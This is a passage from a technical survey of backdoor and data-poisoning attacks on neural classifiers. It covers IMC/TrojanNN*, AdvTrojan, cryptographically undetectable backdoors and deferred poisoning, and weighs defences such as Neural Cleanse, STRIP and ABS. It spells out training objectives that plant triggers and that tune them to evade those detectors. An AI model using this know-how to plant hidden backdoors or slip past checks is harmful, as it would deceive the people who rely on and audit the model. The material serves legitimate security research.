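where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The second term favours small, faint triggers. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, TrojanNN* had an attack success rate 39 percentage points above TrojanNN's. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger 30% as wide as the image and 20% transparent, the difference was 36 points.

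The balance between input and model changes also affects which detectors catch the attack. Pang and colleagues tested the single-image version on the ImageNet subset, increasing the perturbation from zero to 35% of the size needed for evasion alone. The detection rate rose from 17% to 53% for a detector of unusual inputs, but fell from 63% to 44% for a detector of sharp bends in the model's loss around an input. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could choose a balance at which none of three detectors caught more than 43% of the attacks. Running all three would catch at least that many, and probably more.

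TrojanNN* also adds the quantities that two backdoor detectors measure to its training objective. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose reconstructed trigger is unusually small. STRIP blends each incoming image with a clean one; if the prediction stays confident, a trigger is probably overriding the rest of the image. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image, Neural Cleanse's anomaly score was more than 2 points lower for TrojanNN* than for TrojanNN, and its usual detection threshold is 2. STRIP's F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, was more than 0.3 lower. A third detector, ABS, looks for neurons that strongly favour one class. On CIFAR-10, it detected TrojanNN almost every time, but its detection rate for TrojanNN* fell to 40% with the largest triggers.

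Pang and colleagues then combined Neural Cleanse and STRIP. They pasted the trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse onto a clean image and blended it with the incoming image in varying proportions. If the incoming image also carries a trigger, one trigger or the other should dominate every blend, so the model's confidence should barely vary. The combination raised the F1 score against TrojanNN* by less than 0.2, with the smallest gains for small triggers. It did worse than STRIP alone against the original TrojanNN. The combined detector needs a good reconstruction of the trigger, which TrojanNN* makes harder to get.

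### What TrojanZoo found

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared IMC with seven other backdoor attacks on a common platform. This test is broader but not independent, because several researchers worked on both IMC and *TrojanZoo*. The results below are from the final version, published in 2022.

IMC's advantage was largest when the trigger was faint and the images were complex. With a 7×7-pixel trigger that was 80% transparent, it succeeded on 96.6% of images from ten ImageNet classes. The six other attacks tested in that setting succeeded on at most 12%, which is close to chance. On CIFAR-10 its advantage was smaller, and Latent Backdoor, an attack that optimises the model's inner features, also reached 100%.

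A further experiment compared three versions of BadNets to isolate the effect of trigger optimisation. One used a fixed trigger, one optimised the trigger before training, and one optimised it together with the model. At 90% transparency, joint optimisation had a success rate over 60 percentage points higher than the fixed trigger. This is good evidence that optimising the trigger helps, but the figure combines the benefit of choosing a good trigger with that of updating it during training.

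Joint optimisation gained little for opaque triggers. With a single opaque pixel on CIFAR-10, IMC succeeded 99.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% for plain BadNets. Pang and colleagues note that such universal one-pixel perturbations often exist for poisoned models but not for clean ones, so the trigger must work largely because of the poisoning.

The results against defences were mixed. The table compares three attacks on CIFAR-10. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, an anomaly score above 2 counts as a detection.

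| Test | BadNets | TrojanNN | IMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success after adversarial retraining | 10.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Attack success after pruning and fine-tuning | 10.4% | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| Triggered inputs caught by STRIP | 7% | 13% | 99% |
| Neural Cleanse anomaly score | 3.08 | 2.69 | 1.66 |
| ABS anomaly score | 3.02 | 4.16 | 3.15 |

In TrojanZoo's tests, adversarial retraining cut IMC's success by 89.7 percentage points, to about the level of chance. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, which many users would find too much. These results don't directly contradict the 2020 experiment, which tested perturbations fitted to individual images, because TrojanZoo tested a trigger shared by all images. They do rule out the general claim that adversarial retraining fails against joint optimisation.

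IMC's highly optimised trigger helps the attacker against Neural Cleanse but makes the attack easier for STRIP to detect. The trigger dominates the image so thoroughly that the model stays confident even after STRIP blends the image with others, while the weaker BadNets trigger loses its effect.

An attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. Pang and colleagues ran adversarial training while planting the backdoor, and later adversarial retraining had little effect on the resulting model. Another adaptation retrains the model to ignore faint copies of the trigger, because STRIP's blending makes the trigger fainter. This reduced STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points for a 6×6-pixel trigger.

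The adaptation to STRIP had a drawback, however. In the December 2020 version of *TROJANZOO*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues ran ABS on a model adapted to STRIP. ABS found working triggers for all ten classes, although the attacker had planted a backdoor for only one. A defender could tell from this that the model is unsafe, but not which class the attacker chose. This result is more encouraging for combined defences than that of the 2020 ensemble, though the final version of the study omits it.

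Optimised backdoors also survive fine-tuning better than a change of dataset. When a user fine-tuned the whole model, IMC's success rate fell from 100% to 88.7%, while BadNets' fell from 72.4% to 30.4%. But when the attacker planted the backdoor using ImageNet data and the user applied the model to CIFAR-10, IMC succeeded only 14.3% of the time and BadNets 77%. The researchers suggest that the optimised trigger and model overfit to the data used to create them.

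A small, faint trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is hard to detect. In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that detectability depends on how much the backdoor changes the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and that making the trigger small reduces only part of this change. Their definition of a backdoor also requires that the trigger doesn't fool a clean model, which is a useful check on any optimised trigger because it rules out ordinary universal perturbations.

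### Later designs

Retraining the model after every change to the trigger takes a lot of computation. *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023) starts from a similar two-level problem but optimises the trigger on a fixed clean model. *BadCLIP++* (2026), an attack on models like CLIP, also writes a joint objective but optimises the trigger first and then the model. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) searches for a trigger that moves images close to the boundaries between classes, so that the attack needs only a few poisoned examples.

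These designs keep part of the leverage effect without alternating between the two optimisations, because a well-chosen trigger needs less poisoning. *TooBad* (2026) measured this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Optimising the trigger beforehand made planting the backdoor about ten times faster and reduced the share of poisoned data needed.

Alternating optimisation is still used when the part to retrain is small. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) alternates between optimising a trigger and training a network that generates prompts for a larger model. The prompts must be harmless for clean inputs and produce the target class for triggered ones.

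A jointly trained trigger can still be fragile. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) trains a classifier together with a network that creates a trigger for any image and any target class. When *Imperio* (2024) tested it against common defences, JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.64%, and fine-tuning cut it to about 5.5%. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) optimises one trigger across ten simulated fine-tuned versions of a model, while discouraging the trigger from working on the original. The backdoor is meant to stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the model.

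Attackers can also accept a lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to detect. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) tested this with LIRA, a backdoor with a learned trigger, on CIFAR-10. A method for recovering triggers clearly singled out the target class when the backdoor was strong, but after the attacker weakened it, several other classes scored as high or higher.

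## How can a trigger switch off a model's resistance to perturbations?

*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, by Liu, Khalil and colleagues, describes AdvTrojan, an attack whose trigger makes a model vulnerable to perturbations. In most backdoors, the trigger produces the wrong output by itself. The AdvTrojan model resists perturbations about as well as an adversarially trained one until the trigger is present, when it becomes as vulnerable as an ordinary classifier. The attacker has to combine the trigger with a perturbation, because the trigger alone doesn't change the model's answer and a perturbation alone often doesn't either.

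### Training a model to behave in two ways

The direct approach would be to minimise the loss on clean, perturbed and triggered images while maximising it on images that are both triggered and perturbed. Liu and colleagues considered these opposing goals too hard to balance, so they replaced the maximisation with imitation. The attacker first trains an ordinary ("vanilla") classifier, with parameters $\theta_v$, to act as a teacher. Write $A(x;\theta)$ for the adversarial example that PGD finds when it starts from $x$ and attacks the model with parameters $\theta$. The attacker then minimises

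$$\begin{aligned}&\ell(x,y;\theta)+\ell\big(A(x;\theta),\,y;\,\theta\big)\\&+\ell\big(x+r,\,f(x+r;\theta_v);\,\theta\big)+\ell\big(A(x+r;\theta_v),\,f(A(x+r;\theta_v);\theta_v);\,\theta\big).\end{aligned}$$

The top line is standard adversarial training, which teaches the model to output the correct label $y$ on clean images and on adversarial examples made against the model itself. The bottom line trains the model to match the teacher's output on images that carry the trigger $r$. The teacher usually classifies triggered images correctly but usually gets them wrong when they are also perturbed, so the model learns to do the same.

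Knowledge distillation is a common technique that trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Liu and colleagues call their version "vulnerability distillation" because the student also learns the teacher's weaknesses.

The perturbations in the last term come from the teacher, which the attacker keeps. To attack later, the attacker adds the trigger to a new image, runs PGD on the teacher and submits the result to the victim model. This requires neither the victim's parameters nor any trial queries. Ordinary transfer attacks work only if the surrogate and the victim happen to share weaknesses, whereas here training has copied the teacher's weaknesses into the victim.

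Even perturbations from a separately trained vanilla classifier cut the victim's accuracy on triggered images to 10.8% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 7.7% for FMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.4% for CIFAR-10.

### Robust and non-robust features

The proposed explanation relies on a distinction between robust features, which small perturbations can't change much, and non-robust features, which they can. Both kinds help classify ordinary images. In this account, the AdvTrojan model has an internal signal that suppresses the non-robust features when the trigger is absent. The trigger turns this signal off, so the non-robust features start to influence the output.

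A toy model with one non-robust feature $u$ shows how this works. Let $g$ be 1 when the trigger is absent and 0 when it is present, and let

$$q=\max(0,\ u-10g),\qquad s=1-q.$$

The model is correct when the score $s$ is positive. The 1 in the score stands for the robust features. Suppose $u$ is 0.2 in the original image and a perturbation within the budget can raise it to 2.

| Input | $g$ | $u$ | $q$ | Score |
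|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Perturbation only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

To support the account, Liu and colleagues compared an AdvTrojan model with a vanilla model and an adversarially trained one. They added the trigger to 128 images at increasing brightness and measured how far it rotated the feature vector after the convolutional layers. The vector barely rotated in the other two models. In the AdvTrojan model, it rotated a lot once the trigger reached about 60% of full intensity on MNIST and FMNIST, or exceeded 80% on CIFAR-10.

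The measurements show that the model responds strongly to the trigger, which might be true of any backdoored model. They don't show that the features that change are non-robust. A better test would measure how much a perturbation moves each feature with and without the trigger, then suppress the features that move most and check whether the resistance returns.

### Accuracy in the four conditions

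The main experiments used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FMNIST and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.2 for FMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the AdvTrojan model classified images correctly.

| Input | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Trigger only | about the same | about the same | about the same |
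| Perturbation only | 90.8% | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| Both | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Liu and colleagues report that the trigger alone did not change accuracy, but they give no figures for these models. The images in the "perturbation only" row also carried the trigger pattern, at a random location. This makes the comparison fairer, because a white patch is a much larger change than the perturbation budget allows. The collapse in the last row must therefore come from the trigger being in the right place, not just from changing more pixels.

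With the trigger in place, accuracy was close to zero after five PGD steps; no step counts between one and five were tested. Without the trigger, accuracy levelled off, even when the search ran for up to 1,000 steps. Smaller perturbation budgets also lowered accuracy much more with the trigger than without it, although accuracy approached zero only near the budget used in training. A single large gradient step was weaker than PGD but still lowered accuracy considerably.

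The vanilla classifier also misclassified perturbed images without any trigger, so these results don't mean that the trigger makes the model easier to fool than an ordinary one. An attacker gains little from AdvTrojan if the victim would have used an undefended model anyway. The attack is useful against a victim who wants a resistant model and tests for resistance, because the backdoored model gets the same test result as an adversarially trained model without a backdoor.

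Liu and colleagues call this "fake robustness", but the model may really resist attackers who don't know the trigger. They argue that uninformative gradients don't explain the resistance, since accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows. That is only partial evidence. In the toy model, $q$ stays at 0 for any $u$ up to 10 when the trigger is absent, so PGD gets no gradient from the non-robust feature. A gradient-free search would better test whether a real model has adversarial examples that PGD misses for this reason.

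AdvTrojan gives the attacker less control over the output than an ordinary backdoor does. In the table, any wrong answer counts as a success. When the attacker aimed for a particular class, the average success rate across the ten classes was 32% on MNIST, 26% on FMNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it ranged from 10% for the digit 0 to 72% for the digit 8.

The attack also worked on Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, where accuracy was 40.7% on clean images, 12.3% on perturbed images and 0% on images with both the perturbation and the trigger. But users would be unlikely to think a model was robust if its accuracy on perturbed images was only 12.3%.

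### Why backdoor detectors struggle

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small pattern that sends every image to one class by itself, but an AdvTrojan model has no such pattern. It missed 83.77% of the attacked images on MNIST, 87.84% on FMNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. But it flagged one of the ten classes in each of the MNIST and FMNIST models, so a defender who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected both. Liu and colleagues don't report whether Neural Cleanse also flags adversarially trained models without a backdoor, so the flags could be false alarms.

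STRIP missed 80%, 93% and 100% of attacked images when set to raise false alarms on 2% of clean ones. Pang and colleagues proposed combining STRIP with Neural Cleanse to defend against input-model co-optimisation, but this combination missed every attacked image.

Liu and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to look for a pattern that leaves predictions correct but makes images easy to perturb into a given class, and it flagged nothing. This version still looks for one class that stands out, but AdvTrojan makes images easy to perturb into many classes at once. A search for any pattern that lowers the model's overall resistance to perturbations might do better.

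They also tested a certified defence, which uses random noise to calculate a distance within which the prediction can't change. Among attacked images with a certified $L_2$ distance above 0.4, the model classified at most 0.39% correctly. The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so this result doesn't contradict it. Even without the trigger, the attack's perturbations can also reach an $L_2$ size of 8.4 on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, far above 0.4.

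### How much of the training must the attacker control?

Liu and colleagues describe attackers who publish an infected model for others to download, work inside the team that trains the model, or take part in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data. The first two kinds of attacker can choose the training loss, so they can readily use the four-term objective.

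The researchers also say that the attacker only needs to poison the data, as in a conventional backdoor attack, with poisoned examples making up 10% to 20% of the training set. The method does not fully support this claim. The attacker can prepare the triggered images in advance, but the victim has to carry out the adversarial training in the top line of the objective. The victim's training must also accept the teacher's full list of class scores as a label, whereas an ordinary dataset gives one class per image. A victim who applies adversarial training to every example would also apply it to the triggered ones, which could remove the weakness the attacker is trying to plant.

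In the federated test, one malicious participant trained an AdvTrojan model and sent manipulated updates, while ten honest participants each trained on a random tenth of the data. The shared CIFAR-10 model reached about 65% accuracy on both clean and triggered images and over 40% on perturbed ones. On images with both the trigger and a perturbation, accuracy was about 12%, close to chance. The results were similar when the server used Krum, a rule for combining updates meant to resist malicious participants. Without a comparison to an unattacked shared model, it is unclear how much the attack reduced accuracy or whether the participants would have noticed.

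### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

AdvTrojan evaded the detectors that its designers tried, but a better detector might find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard. The attacker trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker flip the model's answer on almost any input by changing the input slightly. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, and the attacker tells paying applicants how to change the amount they request slightly to guarantee approval.

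A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Here, black-box and white-box describe what access the person checking the model has, not what access the attacker has.

**Signatures.** The black-box construction works for any model. A simplified version divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and gives each group a random bit. An input passes the checksum when the parity of the signs in every group matches that group's bit. For $n=20$, an input chosen without knowledge of the bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but the attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most 20 signs, one per group. One more coordinate sets the model's answer.

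Anyone who reads the model's parameters can find the bits and use the backdoor. The full construction therefore replaces the checksum with a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model $\tilde h$ treats its input as a message $w$, a bit $c$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(w,c,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^c & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,c),\\ h(w,c,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

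Without the key, finding even one input on which $\tilde h$ differs from the original model $h$ requires forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid for only one message. But someone who inspects the network may notice its signature checker.

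**Random features.** The white-box construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose features are

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution, draws the offsets $b_i$ at random, and trains only the weights that combine the features. The attacker instead draws each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns:

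$$\phi_i(x+k)\approx-\phi_i(x).$$

For example, if $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i=0.1$, the feature is $\cos(2\pi\cdot0.1)\approx0.81$. If $\langle g_i,k\rangle=2.5$, adding $k$ to $x$ raises the sum to 2.6 and changes the feature to $\cos(2\pi\cdot2.6)\approx-0.81$. Every feature changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. Unlike AdvTrojan, this attack needs no search once the attacker has the key.

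Distinguishing the attacker's vectors from honest ones would mean solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices. Cryptographers expect those lattice problems to be hard even for quantum computers. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who demands proof of honest training also needs proof that the randomness was genuine. However, the key $k$ is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

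### What the theorems mean for certifying robustness

Suppose an ideal training algorithm always produced models with no adversarial examples. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm could produce a model in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an ideal model. Any efficient test that never certified a backdoored model would therefore have to reject nearly all the ideal models too.

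When a tester can only query the model, this holds for every training algorithm, because the signature construction works with any of them. When the tester can see all the parameters, the 2022 proofs cover only a few kinds of network with one hidden layer, so they don't rule out certifying other networks from their weights. They also don't rule out wrapping a suspect model in a procedure that makes it robust, since that doesn't require knowing whether the original was safe.

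Later researchers have tried to extend the proofs to more realistic models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies a related hardness assumption to classifiers with several layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets pre-trained image classifiers. A 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a broader class of networks, including language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes as far from practical. The signature backdoor is easier to build, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a working version for image classification, though processing the signatures adds a lot of computation.

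An attacker who can only poison labels can't get this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that if training can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

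The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting these may be the hardest part in practice. It also covers only backdoors that force a fixed output, so it doesn't strictly apply to AdvTrojan. But AdvTrojan's trigger is a fixed white patch, which a defender could easily learn to recognise from a few examples.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

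Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how an attacker can block fine-tuning, an obvious way to try to remove a backdoor that can't be found. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. A change to any single weight can affect at most one vote, so the output stays the same, every gradient is zero, and gradient descent changes nothing. This leaves a clue, since a user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

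Another proposed defense, smoothing the model with random noise, works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses a larger change, and adding more noise in response makes the model less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a method that queries the model far from the suspect input. Suppose the correct output is $3x+1$ for inputs between 0 and 10, and an attacker supplies a model that is right except between 4.9 and 5.1, where it returns 100. Averaging the model's outputs over a small neighbourhood of 5 still gives 100. But the model returns 7 at $x=2$ and 10 at $x=3$, and the straight line through those two points gives 16 at $x=5$, which is the correct output.

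With many input features, the method picks two random points on a line through the suspect input, extends the line through their outputs to estimate the output at the suspect input, and takes the median estimate over many such pairs. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker can't corrupt the outputs at many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate. The defender doesn't need labelled data, access to the parameters, or knowledge of whether there was a backdoor.

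The guarantee requires the true outputs to be close to a linear function and the inputs to be spread evenly over a convex region. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ on inputs with $n$ features, the basic method needs a model whose error is at most $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 61,000 times smaller than $\delta$. A refined version reduces this dependence on $n$ if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

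Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Photograph labels aren't known to follow any of these functions, so the guarantees don't yet extend to the image classifiers that AdvTrojan targets.

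## Can poisoned data make a model easier to evade without any trigger?

Poisoned data can also make a model fragile on ordinary inputs, whereas AdvTrojan weakens it only when the trigger is present. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who slightly changes the training images, keeps their labels correct and leaves the victim to train as usual. The resulting model should do about as well as a normal one on clean validation images but fail under much smaller perturbations. Anyone can exploit this weakness, even without knowing about the poisoning.

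### Equal loss, unequal curvature

The attack targets the curvature of the loss around each input. For an input with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the Hessian is the table of second derivatives

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

It describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the input moves. A small change $h$ to the input changes the loss by about

$$\ell(x+h)-\ell(x)\approx\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}h+\tfrac12\,h^{\top}Hh.$$

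Suppose two models each give the true class of an input a probability of 82%, which is a loss of 0.2. Near that input, let their losses be

$$\ell_{\text{normal}}=0.2+\tfrac12\left(h_1^2+h_2^2\right),\qquad \ell_{\text{fragile}}=0.2+\tfrac12\left(h_1^2+100\,h_2^2\right).$$

With two classes, a model gets the input wrong once the loss passes 0.7, where the true class has a probability of 50%. A perturbation therefore has to raise the loss by 0.5. In the normal model this takes a change of length 1 in any direction, but in the fragile model changing $h_2$ by 0.1 is enough. Both models have the same validation loss, because validation only measures the loss at $h=0$.

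The slope of the loss matters too. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive bounds on the smallest perturbation that fools a model when this quadratic approximation holds. If the gradient $g$ points in the direction of greatest curvature $\nu$, the bounds meet at

$$\|r\|=\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right),$$

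where $c$ is the required rise in loss. With $\|g\|=1$ and $c=0.5$, increasing $\nu$ from 1 to 100 reduces the perturbation from 0.41 to 0.09. With no curvature at all it would be 0.5, so a steep slope can make a model fragile by itself. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives an example in which a robustness certificate that ignored the slope underestimated the increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

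There is good evidence that curvature affects robustness. A ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty was 36% accurate under PGD with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0% for a normally trained model and 44% for an adversarially trained one.

### How deferred poisoning raises the curvature

Deferred poisoning rewards the quantity that this defence penalises. Write $\delta$ for the change to a training image. The attacker solves

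$$\min_{\theta,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x,y;\theta)+\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)-\mathrm{tr}(H^{\top}H),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the poisoned image $x+\delta$. The first two terms keep the loss low on clean and poisoned images. The last term, which He and colleagues call Hessian singularisation, is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $H$. It is 2 for the normal model in the example and 10,001 for the fragile one.

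The name refers to a Hessian whose largest curvature is far greater than its smallest, but the term doesn't require this. A Hessian with a curvature of 100 in both directions would score 20,000. What a high score does guarantee is a large maximum curvature, because the largest singular value satisfies

$$\sigma_{\max}(H)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H^{\top}H)/n}.$$

For the fragile model the bound is 71 and the true value is 100.

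The attacker alternates between two steps:

1. Train a model on the clean and poisoned images, lowering the loss on both.
2. Hold the model fixed and adjust each $\delta$ to lower the loss and raise the curvature, within the budget.

The training step has no curvature term, so the attacker can only place poisoned images where the current model's loss already curves sharply, and relies on later training to keep or increase that curvature. He and colleagues support this with experiments but give no proof.

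The poison may also work partly by making the model's scores steeper. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. point out that networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, are piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of their scores are zero almost everywhere. They therefore measure how the gradient changes over a finite distance. He et al. use exact second derivatives on ReLU networks, which capture little beyond the curvature that the loss function adds to the scores, and that curvature grows with the slope of the scores.

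Computing the full Hessian took about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images. He and colleagues replaced it with $\|Hz\|^2$ for a single unit vector $z$, which took 0.008 seconds. In the example, this shortcut gives a value between 1 and 10,000 for the fragile model, depending on the direction of $z$. In the experiments, however, it worked nearly as well as the full Hessian. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 took about four hours.

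### Accuracy before and after poisoning

In the main experiments, He and colleagues poisoned every training image in CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet, changing each pixel by at most 3/255. They generated the poison with a VGG16 network and trained several architectures on the poisoned images. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under PGD with a fixed budget of 1/255.

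| Dataset and network | Clean images, normal model | Clean images, poisoned model | PGD, normal model | PGD, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81% | 76% | 65% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% | 88% | 88% | 53% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 94% | 89% | 83% | 61% |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 92% | 88% | 81% | 55% |

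Poisoning made evasion easier at a fixed budget, and the lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of the change. Of the CIFAR-10 images that each VGG16 classified correctly, about 80% were still classified correctly after PGD on the normal model, compared with 28% on the poisoned one. The poison also transferred to the ResNets, although they differ from the network that generated it.

Poisoning lowered VGG16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 percentage points, a drop that a developer who knew the usual score would notice. He et al. describe the clean accuracies of normal and poisoned models as almost the same, which is true on Tiny ImageNet, where they differed by at most one point.

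The evidence of fragility is more mixed on Tiny ImageNet. Poisoning reduced the smallest successful perturbation, measured relative to the size of the image, by 12% to 16% for PGD but by about two-thirds for DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary under the $L_2$ norm.

The PGD search may also have been too weak. In every row of the table, a single gradient step lowered accuracy more than PGD did, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. The worst-case accuracy of all these models is probably lower than the table shows.

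A budget of 1/255 is very small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that PGD at 4/255 reduced a normal CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0.2%. An attacker who can make changes as large as 4/255 therefore gains little from poisoning an undefended model, so the attack matters most when perturbations have to be tiny.

Poisoned models were also less accurate than clean ones under random noise, by 11 to 38 percentage points across three networks and four kinds of synthetic noise. With Gaussian noise, for example, the CIFAR-10 VGG16 was 80% accurate when trained on clean data and 45% when trained on poisoned data. He et al. warn that fog, rain and changing light could have similar effects, but synthetic noise is only a rough substitute for these.

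The noise results suggest that the poison affected the loss in many directions. If the loss curved sharply in only one direction of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, random noise would on average raise the loss through that curvature only 1/3,072 as much as a perturbation of the same length in that direction.

### How much of the data must the attacker poison?

He et al. varied the share of poisoned images for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the smallest successful perturbation as a percentage of the image's size.

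| Share poisoned | Clean accuracy | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 87% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 86% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Poisoning a fifth of the images had little effect. Poisoning 40% to 60% may suit an attacker better than poisoning all of them, because it does much of the damage while lowering clean accuracy by only two or three points.

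The same measurements help show whether a backdoored model is easier to fool without its trigger, which the backdoor experiments left open. He and colleagues conclude that it isn't, but in their figures, four types of backdoor reduced the smallest DeepFool perturbation by 23% to 46%, compared with 73% for deferred poisoning. For PGD, the reductions were 11% to 19%, compared with 47% for deferred poisoning. The backdoored models were also four to six points less accurate on clean images, which could explain some of the reductions. DeepFool accepts any wrong class, so its results don't show that the backdoor's target class became easier to reach.

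### Would a robustness test reveal the damage?

A test with a perturbation budget of 1/255 would show a large difference between a normal and a poisoned model. At the more common budget of 8/255, both would score close to zero unless the developer had used adversarial training. The tester also needs a normal score for comparison, for example from a model trained on a smaller set of trusted images. Measuring accuracy under random noise takes less compute and doesn't require gradients.

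Another option is to measure curvature directly, provided it is measured with respect to the input. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that backdoor poisoning in a simple linear classifier raised curvature much more with respect to the input than with respect to the weights. Deferred poisoning seems to have a similar effect, since a training method that flattens the loss with respect to the weights gave He and colleagues' models almost no protection.

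A low input curvature doesn't rule out every kind of poisoning. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses backdoors in kernel regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. In one version, a backdoor that shifts the output by $\Delta$ adds an input curvature of

$$\frac{r^2}{L^4}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned training examples, and $L$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. With $L=1$ and $r=0.1$, a shift of 1 adds a curvature of only 0.01. Deferred poisoning can't hide in this way if it works by raising the curvature.

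### Earlier attacks on robust training

Before deferred poisoning, researchers had already used poisoned data to undermine models that developers had trained to be robust. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked a certified defence based on smoothing with random noise. If the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and the runner-up wins $p_B$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

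$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

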